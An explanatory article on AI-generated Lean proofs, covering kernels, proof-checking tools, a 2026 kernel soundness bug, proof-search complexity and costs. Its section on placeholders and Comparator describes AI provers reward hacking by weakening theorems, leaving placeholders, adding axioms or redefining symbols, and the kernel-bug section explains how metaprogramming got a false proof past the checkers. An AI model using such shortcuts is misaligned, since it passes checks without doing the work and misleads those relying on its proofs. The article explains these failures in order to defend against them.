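# Formally verified AI work: the cost of finding proofs and the difficulty of verifying real software

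## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as a precise written description requires. A proof covers every input the description allows, while testing checks the program's results on only some inputs. Experts used to write these proofs slowly by hand, but AI systems now write many of them. A much smaller program can check the finished proof, so people can trust the result without having to trust the AI system.

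A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Much of the AI work of 2026 uses Lean, which is also a programming language, so one file can contain both a program and the theorems about it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), told Ben Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that Lean is a large program but users need to trust only its kernel, the part that checks proofs.

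### Statement, proof and kernel

A complete Lean theorem can be very short:

```lean
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement is `1 + 1 = 2`. Everything after `:=` is the proof. Here it consists of one tactic, a small program that tries to construct a proof. The tactic `rfl` (for "reflexivity") uses the rule that everything equals itself.

The line leaves some details out, such as what kind of number `1` is and which addition `+` stands for. In a step called elaboration, Lean fills in these details (natural numbers, and addition on them), runs the tactic and writes out the full proof, called the proof term. The kernel then checks this term. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers, so the kernel checks a proof by checking its type. The term that `rfl` supplies has the type `2 = 2`.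 The kernel evaluates `1 + 1` to `2`, finds that the two types agree, and accepts the theorem.

For `1 + 1 = 3` the tactic would fail with an error. If a faulty tactic produced a term anyway, the kernel would compare 2 with 3 and reject the term. This is why, as Lean's reference manual explains, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, the property that the system never accepts a proof of a false statement. Similarly, if an AI system writes a bad proof, whether by mistake or to deceive, a correct kernel will reject it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, describes the kernel as a minimal implementation of Lean's logic.

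Stating something is different from proving it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean will compile that definition, but not a proof of the statement.

### The three parts of a verified program

Proofs about programs have the same form, with a program in the place of the numbers:

```lean
def twice (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

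theorem twice_correct (n : Nat) : twice n = 2 * n := by
  unfold twice
  omega
```

The first line is the program model, the mathematical description of the program that the theorem is about. The formal specification is the statement that `twice n` equals `2 * n` for every natural number `n`. The last two lines are the proof. `unfold` replaces `twice n` with `n + n`, and `omega`, a tactic for arithmetic on whole numbers, proves that `n + n` equals `2 * n`. "This program is verified" always means that there is a program model, a formal specification and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. The kernel checks only the proof, not whether anyone wanted a doubling function or whether the software on a customer's machine computes the same thing as `twice`. Natural numbers in Lean have no upper limit, but an unsigned 32-bit integer in C or Rust stops at 4,294,967,295, so a C function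 that looks just like `twice` can give a wrong answer even though the theorem is true.

In *Lean*, a talk given in May 2026, de Moura presented a larger case with the same structure. A general-purpose AI system had converted zlib, a widely used compression library in C, to Lean and proved the Lean version correct. The theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original, for any compression level and any data smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes. The size limit is a precondition, a requirement that inputs must meet for the theorem to apply. The theorem also doesn't cover the original C library, because the program model is the Lean version.

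Most software is not written in Lean, so somebody has to produce a Lean model of it before proving anything about it there. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used a tool called Aeneas to translate programs from Rust. Their theorems are about the translated program, so, as they note, each result holds for that program even if the translation is imperfect. To check the translation, they ran the Rust and Lean versions on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions line by line from CPython, the standard implementation of Python, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proof. In both projects, the proof shows that the model meets its specification, while the evidence that the model matches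 the code people run comes from testing. The translation is therefore part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish.

### Placeholders, axioms and Comparator

A proof that Lean accepts can still have gaps or rest on false assumptions. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which a user can write in place of any proof. It lets people draft a long argument and fill in the steps later. Elaboration turns `sorry` into an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Users can also declare their own axioms, and if one is false, they can use it to prove anything.

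The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Lean's manual tells users to expect at most three names:

- `propext`, by which two propositions that imply each other are equal;
- `Quot.sound`, which makes related elements equal once a user has grouped them into classes;
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any type that has one.

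The name `sorryAx` in the list means that a proof is missing somewhere. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on the output of compiled code, so trusting the proof also requires trusting Lean's compiler. The list matters because the editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`.

These checks suffice for honest authors who make mistakes. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in a separate category, along with code written to deceive the user or exploit bugs. An AI system whose only goal is to get its file accepted can take several shortcuts. Ganguly and colleagues list three: weakening the theorem, leaving a `sorry` and introducing an axiom. They treat these as reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the task. A system can also use Lean's flexible notation to redefine a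 symbol, so that the theorem reads as before but means something else.

Lean FRO built a tool called Comparator for this situation. The person who wants the proof writes a Challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` where the proof should go. The prover returns a Solution file with the same statement and an actual proof. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool then takes these steps:

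1. It builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which their code should not be able to reach the rest of the machine, and exports the results as data.
2. It confirms that the theorem's statement, together with all the definitions behind it, is identical in the two exports. A redefined symbol shows up here.
3. It checks the proof's axioms against a list of permitted ones.
4. It runs the whole Solution through the kernel again.

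Ganguly and colleagues used this as their acceptance test. Their AI agents could edit only the body of a proof, and the researchers disregarded an agent's own report of success.

Comparator can still accept a worthless solution if the Challenge is badly posed. In one example from its documentation, the Challenge leaves a definition open, and the solver must supply a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for open definitions. Ordinary Challenges also need a careful reader, and the first question in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one.

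### The kernel bug of July 2026

All of this depends on the kernel being correct, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's was not. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and without `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that has no valid proof, and reported the problem as issue 14576.

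A proof of `False` is the worst thing a kernel can accept, because in Lean's logic every other statement follows from it. According to Lutra Security's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-72844*, the proof in this case used no axioms, so `#print axioms` would have shown nothing unusual. The developers acknowledged in the Lean release notes of 28 July 2026 that Comparator gave no protection either.

The bug was in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type that a user defines by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested when those members sit inside another type, as in a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) explains that this step dropped any parameters that the data didn't use, and the kernel never checked them.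 An attacker could put an ill-typed expression in one of these parameters and derive a contradiction from it. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake that does not affect Lean's underlying theory. The team pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and a follow-up change tightened the rules for such parameters.

Someone proving theorems in the usual way would not have run into the bug, because Lean's front end, the elaborator, catches the ill-typed expression. Kumar's file bypassed that check with metaprogramming, code that can pass a definition straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected the idea. He argued that the elaborator is untrusted by design and that an attacker can bypass it anyway by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. His argument seems right, but it means that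 every line of the kernel has to withstand deliberate attack.

Nanoda failed for a different reason. It did check the neglected parameters, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed, and the disproof exploited that bug too. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI system had seen the nanoda bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. He prefers an older design in which a protected data type allows only the rules of inference to create theorems, and the system need not store proofs.

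De Moura reported on 1 August that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in security, had found further mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The September release closed three more ways to prove `False`, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. According to the Lean release notes of 14 September 2026, nanoda caught both exploits for the first but accepted the bogus proof for the second. The third depended on a memory fault in Lean's runtime and did not affect kernels built without that runtime. A second checker therefore stops many errors but misses some, particularly where its author followed the original design. The checker lean4lean, for example, had the July bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

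*Lean4Lean* (2024) had set out testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as three defences, and by October Lean FRO had turned to the third. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. Some circularity remains, since the official Lean kernel checked that proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The extra safety adds little time, as con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

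The new routine had a prominent trial in November 2026, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that the checkers nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean all accepted the proof. Deliberate cheating by AI systems has so far been less of a problem than the summer's bugs might suggest. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

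Several kernels agree, and two of them are verified, so a false theorem getting past the checkers is now one of the less likely ways for verified software to fail. Even a perfect kernel would not solve the larger difficulties. Someone has to find each proof, which takes computing effort. Practical software is harder to model than mathematics, and its behavior also depends on compilers, runtimes and hardware. Specifications can miss what people meant, and proofs have to be updated when the code changes.

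## Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

The kernel checks a finished proof from beginning to end, and the time this takes depends mainly on the proof's length and any calculations it contains. Finding a proof means choosing each step before knowing whether it will help complete the proof. If a proof needs ten steps and 30 look plausible at each point, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences, while checking any one of them means checking only ten steps.

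A short program shows what makes the choice hard. The function `revAcc` reverses a list by moving its elements one by one onto a second list, the accumulator `acc`:

```lean
def revAcc : List Nat → List Nat → List Nat
  | [],      acc => acc
  | x :: xs, acc => revAcc xs (x :: acc)

theorem revAcc_eq (xs acc : List Nat) :
    revAcc xs acc = xs.reverse ++ acc := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
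  | nil => simp [revAcc]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [revAcc, ih]

theorem revAcc_nil (xs : List Nat) :
    revAcc xs [] = xs.reverse := by
  simp [revAcc_eq]
```

The goal is to prove the last theorem, that `revAcc` gives the same result as Lean's own `reverse` when the accumulator starts empty. Direct induction, the obvious approach, fails. It requires proving the claim for the empty list and then for a list `x :: xs` (the element `x` followed by the list `xs`), assuming that it holds for `xs`. But after one step `x` is on the accumulator, and the assumption covers only an empty accumulator. The proof above works because it starts with a more general theorem, `revAcc_eq`, which holds for every accumulator. That theorem does not appear in the original statement, so a person or an AI system has to think of it. After that, `simp`, Lean's tactic for simplifying expressions, completes nearly all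 of the proof.

### Undecidability and proofs of limited length

A computer could search for a proof by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. If the statement has a proof, this search eventually finds it. If it has none, the search runs forever, and an observer watching it run cannot tell whether a proof is still to come. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no cleverer method removes this difficulty. The blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes his claim that no machine, given any formula U of the logic he studied, "will eventually say whether U is provable". Searching for a refutation at the same time settles many cases but not all, because, as Kurt Gödel had already shown, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements with neither a proof nor a refutation.

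When a search for a proof fails, the claim may be false or just hard to prove. One of the theorems that Ganguly and colleagues gave their AI agents is that a standard merge sort, given between 1 and 50,000 numbers, returns a result instead of failing or running forever. The theorem does not require the result to be in order. An informal argument for it fits in a paragraph, but the agents neither proved nor refuted it in 30 minutes, which is not evidence that the theorem is false.

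The question of whether a statement has a proof becomes decidable if the proof's length is limited. Gödel raised this version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking whether a given statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer. As Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a computer can always answer by checking all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. For n = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ strings.

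Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length limit is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Here the evidence is the proof. In Lean, the limit must cover the work of checking as well as the length, because a short proof can set off a very long calculation. The logician Sam Buss proved that the problem is NP-complete even in propositional logic, which deals only with combinations of true and false statements. A fast general method for finding short proofs would therefore solve every other problem in NP quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

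Most mathematicians believe that finding proofs is much harder than anyone has proved it to be. Buss confirmed Gödel's claim that the time a deterministic Turing machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of k symbols cannot grow more slowly than k. This lower bound is far below 2ᵏ steps.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a well-known conjecture about how large that gap is for another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c greater than zero.

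OpenAI announced an algorithm on 26 October that beats every such bound, with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own a day later in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof, and reported that an internal Claude model had found its core with 14 million output tokens and no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation a month later.

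The result changes little for proof search. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than a fixed fraction of n, so the running time is still far from the polynomial time that would settle P versus NP. The speed-up also does not carry over to all of NP, because other problems must first be translated into 3-SAT, which usually adds many variables. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem for this reason.

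Fortnow also mentions a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux observed, which applies directly to proofs. If a Turing machine can guess and check an answer in T steps, a deterministic one can find an answer in time 2 to the power of about T (log log T)³ / √(log T). For proof search, T is the number of steps needed to write down and check a proof. The bound improves on trying every string only when checking takes hardly more steps than the proof has symbols, and a kernel that has to compare types and evaluate expressions usually takes far more.

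Even for 3-SAT, the gain can't be achieved in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the refutation paper's parameters, that the version of the algorithm with the best bound still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation does remove one reason for pessimism. Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on ETH and no longer have that support, though Computational Complexity points out that they may still be true.

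### Repeated attempts and separate lemmas

Worst-case theory says little about the theorems that people actually want to prove, and AI systems find proofs for many of them. A better guide to the effort is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If that chance is p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

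If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. This strategy is possible because the kernel can check every attempt automatically, so no human has to search through hundreds of bad proofs for the correct one.

Long proofs defeat the strategy. Suppose a theorem needs twenty lemmas (smaller theorems used along the way) and the system has an even chance of proving each one. An attempt that writes the whole proof at once succeeds only if all twenty come out right, which happens once in 2²⁰, or about a million, attempts. If the system instead works on each lemma separately and keeps those that Lean accepts, it needs two attempts per lemma on average, or 40 in total. In general, with m lemmas, the average is 1/pᵐ attempts for the whole proof at once and m/p for the lemmas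 one at a time. For twenty lemmas:

| Chance of proving each lemma | Average attempts, whole proof at once | Average attempts, one lemma at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 22 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 10% | 10²⁰ | 200 |

In the top row, the whole-proof method needs fewer attempts, but each attempt is twenty times as long, so the system writes about seven times as much text. The advantage of proving the lemmas separately becomes very large as they get harder. But the calculation assumes that someone has already found the right twenty lemmas.

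### When more attempts do not help

A prover's chance of success on each attempt varies from problem to problem. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) compares provers on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition mathematics in Lean. One specialized model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 74.6% of the problems within four attempts each. If every problem had the same chance on every attempt, that chance would be about 29%, and 20 attempts would solve 99.9% of the problems. But 8,192 attempts solved only 92.2%, leaving 19 problems unsolved. Newer systems solve the whole collection, but this model had almost no chance of solving some of the problems, which its average success rate did not show.

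Sometimes a search has no chance of finding a proof because the goal is false. AI systems often propose lemmas that look right but are false. For example, a − b + b equals a in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negative values. Lean therefore defines 2 − 3 as 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. Varambally and colleagues found that missing hypotheses and errors from this kind of truncation were common in the lemmas their system proposed. The remedy is to look for a refutation as well as a proof. A counterexample ends a hopeless search and helps the system correct the lemma.

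A missing lemma has much the same effect. Trying to prove `revAcc_nil` by plain induction gets stuck at the same place every time, so repeating the attempt doesn't help. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes similar failures in proofs about a program that merges overlapping intervals. Some goals became unmanageable once the system replaced the program's functions with their definitions, and fresh attempts from there "could only fail again". The system got past them by proving a general lemma about when two results must be equal. With that lemma, several theorems about the program needed no reasoning about its sorting step.

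Bad decompositions are harder to detect. Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas implies a theorem, but not that the lemmas are true or easier to prove than the theorem. At the extreme, a system could propose the theorem itself as its only lemma. *Maestro* (2026), which presents a prover with one coordinator and many parallel workers, explains why a wide search does not solve this problem. A long proof needs several rounds of decomposition, and the number of possible routes multiplies with each round. If four decompositions look equally good at each of five levels and only one of the four works, then one route in 1,024 leads to a proof. Maestro's coordinator therefore has other options when a proof attempt fails, and does not split the goal automatically.

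### From single tactics to whole proofs

The early language-model provers built a proof one tactic at a time. At each step, Lean displays a proof state, which lists what remains to be proved and the available assumptions. The model proposes several tactics, Lean runs each of them, and every tactic that works produces a new state. The states form a tree, and a scoring rule decides which one to extend next. The search ends when some branch has nothing left to prove. GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever introduced in 2020, worked this way. HyperTree Proof Search, from 2022, added a search method, related to one used in game-playing programs, that puts more effort into branches that did well in earlier trials.

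With this method, a bad first step can look promising for a long time. In the `revAcc` example, plain induction proves the empty-list case immediately, so a scoring rule is likely to favor that branch. The system may then try hundreds of tactics on the other case before it goes back to the beginning.

Baldur, from 2023, had a language model write an entire proof and then repair it using the proof assistant's error message. A model that writes whole proofs can plan ahead, but a single error makes the proof fail. Repair reduces this problem because the next attempt can keep the parts that worked. In the comparison by Varambally and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with self-correction solved 92.6% of the miniF2F problems in 1,024 attempts, slightly more than it solved in 8,192 attempts without it. Each corrected attempt involves extra writing, so computation falls by less than a factor of eight.

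ByteDance's researchers argue in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) that tactic-by-tactic provers call Lean too often and whole-proof provers call it too rarely. Their prover submits one lemma at a time. It stores each lemma that Lean accepts and can use it later without writing it out again. It can also search Mathlib for existing theorems and run Python to test a conjecture numerically before trying to prove it.

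### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Hilbert, the system that Varambally and colleagues built, shows how a prover can find the lemmas for itself. It combines a specialized prover model with a general-purpose reasoning model and proceeds as follows:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If they all fail, the general model looks up related theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch, in which each intermediate claim has the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof.
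3. Lean checks the sketch, which confirms that the theorem follows if the claims are true.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each claim.
5. The general model examines any claim that is left. If it judges the claim false or badly stated, the system goes back and revises the sketch.
6. If the claim seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof of it, stopping at 30 lines.
7. Any claim that is still unproved goes through the same procedure, down to a depth of five levels.

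Running the prover first saves computation. The prover uses less compute than the other model, and a valid proof shows that a claim is true, so the system runs the other model only on claims that the prover has not proved.

Varambally and colleagues tested how much splitting problems contributed. Without it, the prover solved about 75% of the miniF2F problems. Two levels of splitting raised this to 98.4%, and the full Hilbert system reached 99.2%, compared with 92.2% for the same prover making thousands of independent attempts. Hilbert used at most 11,300 model calls on any one problem. Looking up existing theorems reduced the general model's average from 862 calls to 548 on problems that needed splitting, and helped the system solve slightly more problems.

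Later systems use the same basic method but organize the work differently. *Turing Agent* (2026) uses a graph to record which claims depend on which. It accepts a decomposition only after Lean verifies that the smaller claims imply the larger one, and it can then assign independent claims to several agents at once. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies the approach to verified code. That system also tries a complete proof first. If it splits the proof, it reassembles the pieces and runs Lean on the result again. It limits the recursion so that a failed branch cannot use computation indefinitely.

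*ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes a system that builds proofs about whether real-time software meets its deadlines, and gives a simple example of how it recovers from failure. The main agent splits a lemma into A and B. One subagent proves A, but another fails on B. The main agent keeps the proof of A, splits B into C and D, and assigns them to subagents. Once both are proved, it checks that all the pieces fit together. A whole-proof system might have discarded the proof of A.

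For programs, the code often suggests the lemmas. In the interval-merging example from *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, the system split each fact about the program into three: one about inserting a single interval, one about sorting all the intervals, and one about merging a sorted list. It proved all 56 theorems in the set. A few lemmas, such as the one that sorting leaves the intervals in order, contributed to more than half of the theorems, and seven of the theorems served as lemmas for others. This reuse makes splitting even less work than the m/p formula suggests, because the system has to prove a difficult lemma only once and can use it many times.

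### Learning from checked proofs

Besides splitting theorems to change how a system uses its attempts, developers can use reinforcement learning to change p itself. The model attempts many theorems, and training adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Proof assistants suit this training because they can check attempts without a human grader. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the reward was 1 if Lean verified a complete proof and −1 otherwise.

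Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of training problems that the model proved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt also went from about 15 tool calls to 10, and from about 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 17,000. The gains carried over to a test set of 200 university competition problems.

The method is limited because a model learns little from a problem on which every attempt fails. ByteDance's team removed theorems that the starting model could not prove under any form of prompting. They also removed those it proved too easily, so training concentrated on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

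The team trained another model to write sketches. Passing Lean's check was not enough to earn a reward, because a sketch can be valid but useless. A sketch also needed at least three lemmas and a good score from an AI judge, which took into account whether the lemmas were easier than the theorem. Sketches with even one false lemma were rejected. The researchers found that looking for errors in the lemmas took less compute with a model reasoning in ordinary language than with the formal prover. The judge can be wrong, but its mistakes only waste time, because Lean still checks the final proof.

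Even after training, a system still has to search for proofs of difficult theorems. ByteDance's earlier system, *Seed-Prover* (2025), proved 201 of 657 university competition problems in its light search setting and needed heavier settings for others. With *Seed-Prover 1.5*, each doubling of computing effort added about the same number of new solutions, and the last ones were found in the 53rd hour.

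### EasyProver's recursive agents

EasyProver, which Ganguly and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services, uses a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no further training. Its search starts with one agent that can read and edit files, inspect Lean's proof states, look up theorems and start other agents. A parent agent can give a child a lemma to prove or a different strategy to try. The child has the same tools and can start its own agents, so the search grows as needed. On the hardest proofs, a single run used more than 300 sub-agents.

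Each child agent starts with a private copy of the project and an empty context (the text the model has in front of it). It may make dozens of tool calls trying to prove a lemma, but the parent receives only a finished proof, a counterexample or a partial finding. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so if every failed attempt stayed in one conversation, there would soon be too little room for the problem itself. Separate contexts allow the total search to be much larger than any one agent's context could hold. The parent receives each result as soon as it is ready, so an early counterexample can redirect the search while other children are still working.

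EasyProver's structure resembles the tree search of the older provers, but the system chooses branches differently. A conventional tree search uses statistics, such as how often it has visited a branch and how well earlier trials went. In EasyProver, the parent agent reads what its children found and decides which branches to continue, change or drop. The parent can learn from a counterexample why a lemma is false, information that an average score doesn't include.

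EasyProver also keeps the agent's context small when searching for a single proof step. Its tactic prober runs many candidate tactics on a proof state in parallel and returns only one that works. In Ganguly and colleagues' example, the successful tactic is about 30 tokens long, while the output of all the probes totals about 30,000. The agent's context therefore grows by about a thousandth of what it would if the agent ran the probes itself and read every error message.

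EasyProver allows 64 sub-agents and 16 computationally heavy Lean queries to run at once in each process. So many agents produce more requests than one machine running Lean can handle, so EasyProver sends the Lean work to a separate service called InfiniLean. Existing tools usually run Lean on the agent's own machine and identify a proof by its location on disk. InfiniLean instead receives the Lean source text over the network, so any free server can process any request, and the number of servers rises and falls with demand.

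The servers also keep Mathlib loaded, which avoids the slowest part of a check. A Lean file normally begins by importing the libraries it uses, which takes tens of seconds in this setup. Once they are loaded, a check takes about 0.2 seconds. At 30 seconds per import, a thousand checks would take more than eight hours of machine time if each started fresh, but a little over three minutes on these servers.

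When an agent finds an apparent proof, EasyProver copies it into the main solution file, checks it again and undoes the change if the check fails. The search ends when the first proof passes. InfiniLean's answers only guide the agents, and Comparator makes the final decision.

Ganguly and colleagues did not test these components separately, because each variant would have required another full run over their benchmarks. They also did not test the same model with ordinary access to Lean but without the rest of the system. Their results show that the combination works, but not how much of the success comes from the separate contexts, the parallel probing or the use of a very capable model. The experiments with Hilbert are better evidence that splitting theorems helps, because Varambally and colleagues varied the depth of splitting while keeping the models fixed. Those models date from 2025,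 though, and a stronger one may be able to plan and repair a long proof with much less outside structure.

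## What proofs cost in money, tokens and time

To search for a proof, an AI model reads and writes tokens, which providers sell by the million. Lean needs processor time to elaborate and check each attempt. Running more agents at once can shorten the search without lowering the bill. People also spend hours stating the problem, directing the agents and cleaning up the result. Published figures usually cover tokens and elapsed time but rarely people's hours, although those were once nearly the whole cost.

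### Verification by hand

The standard example from before AI is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, with full control of the hardware). Its developers proved it correct in Isabelle. According to Brendan (2026), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code. Assuming a person-year costs $150,000, the total is $3 million, or about $345 per line. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites the team's retrospective, which reports that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation.

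CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, has about eight lines of proof for each line of compiler code, according to the developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

AI systems have not made proofs shorter, but nobody has to write them by hand anymore. The six EasyProver proofs about Rust programs that Ganguly and colleagues examined in detail have between 5 and 22 lines of proof per line of Rust. The longest takes 1,167 lines to prove one property of a 55-line program, which is close to the seL4 ratio. Langley argues that once a theorem's statement is right, it hardly matters what its proof looks like, unless people will have to update the proof or it is so complicated that the checker runs out of memory.

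### How a search spends its tokens

The most detailed cost accounts come from *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a free proving service for researchers. The service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training in proofs. It proved 1,896 of 2,012 entries from eight Lean benchmarks. The model ran on a university supercomputer at no charge, so the researchers priced its tokens at DeepSeek's off-peak list rates.

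Those rates depend heavily on the kind of token. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step. The provider can store its processing of the unchanged part, and charges only $0.003 per million tokens for this cached input. New input costs $0.15 per million, and output, including the model's reasoning, costs $0.60. In EUREKA's successful searches, cached input made up 97% of the tokens but only 20% of the cost, while reasoning made up 1.3% of the tokens and 51% of the cost. A raw token count is therefore a poor guide to price.

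Caching also keeps long searches affordable. Over a long mathematics search, the conversation grew from about 45,000 tokens to 440,000, but the cost of each step only tripled. The saving depends on the provider's pricing. If cached input had been ten times as expensive, the whole evaluation would have cost $900 instead of $307.

Much of the money goes to planning. The model did 59% of its reasoning in the first third of a search on mathematics problems, and 50% in the first third on programs. After that, it mostly tested small variations in Lean.

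Checking those variations took little time. In searches with a single agent, the model accounted for 86% of elapsed time and Lean for 9%. Lean's share is low partly because EUREKA, like EasyProver, keeps Mathlib loaded on a shared pool of servers. Searches with several agents can use Lean more heavily. On one competition problem, three helper agents spent between 31% and 49% of their time waiting for it. The dollar figures exclude the Lean servers, other hardware and energy.

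### Counting the failures

An average cost per proof can mislead if it leaves out failed searches. Suppose a prover attempts 100 theorems, proves 50 at $5 each, and gives up on the other 50 after spending $20 on each. Averaging only the successes gives $5 per proof. But the total cost is $250 + $1,000 = $1,250, or $12.50 per theorem attempted and $25 per proof obtained.

In general, if a success costs s on average, a failure costs f, and the prover succeeds on a fraction q of the theorems, each proof costs

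s + f(1 − q)/q.

If a successful attempt costs $5 and a failed one costs $20, a proof costs about $7 on average when the prover succeeds 90% of the time. On theorems hard enough that it succeeds only 10% of the time, the average rises to $185, of which $180 is spent on failed attempts.

EUREKA's reported costs include the 116 entries it never proved. These were 6% of all entries but accounted for 27% of the spending, at about 72 cents each, compared with 12 cents for each proved entry. The table gives costs in US cents for six of the benchmarks. Its last column shows the total spent on each benchmark divided by the number of proofs obtained.

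| Benchmark | Proved | Successful run (median) | All runs, per entry (mean) | All runs, per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (small programs) | 188 of 189 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| NTP4VC (proof obligations from real software) | 585 of 600 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| AlgoVeri (the agent also writes the program) | 77 of 77 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 9 |
| PutnamBench (university competition problems) | 670 of 672 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 17 |
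| StochBench (graduate-level probability) | 354 of 450 | 6.9 | 20.5 | 26 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 5 of 6 | 23.3 | 255.9 | 307 |

On StochBench, the average cost per proof, including failed runs, was nearly four times the cost of the median successful run. On the six Olympiad problems it was 13 times, though six problems are too few to show much. Failed runs explain only part of these gaps, because a few very expensive searches also raise the mean while barely affecting the median.

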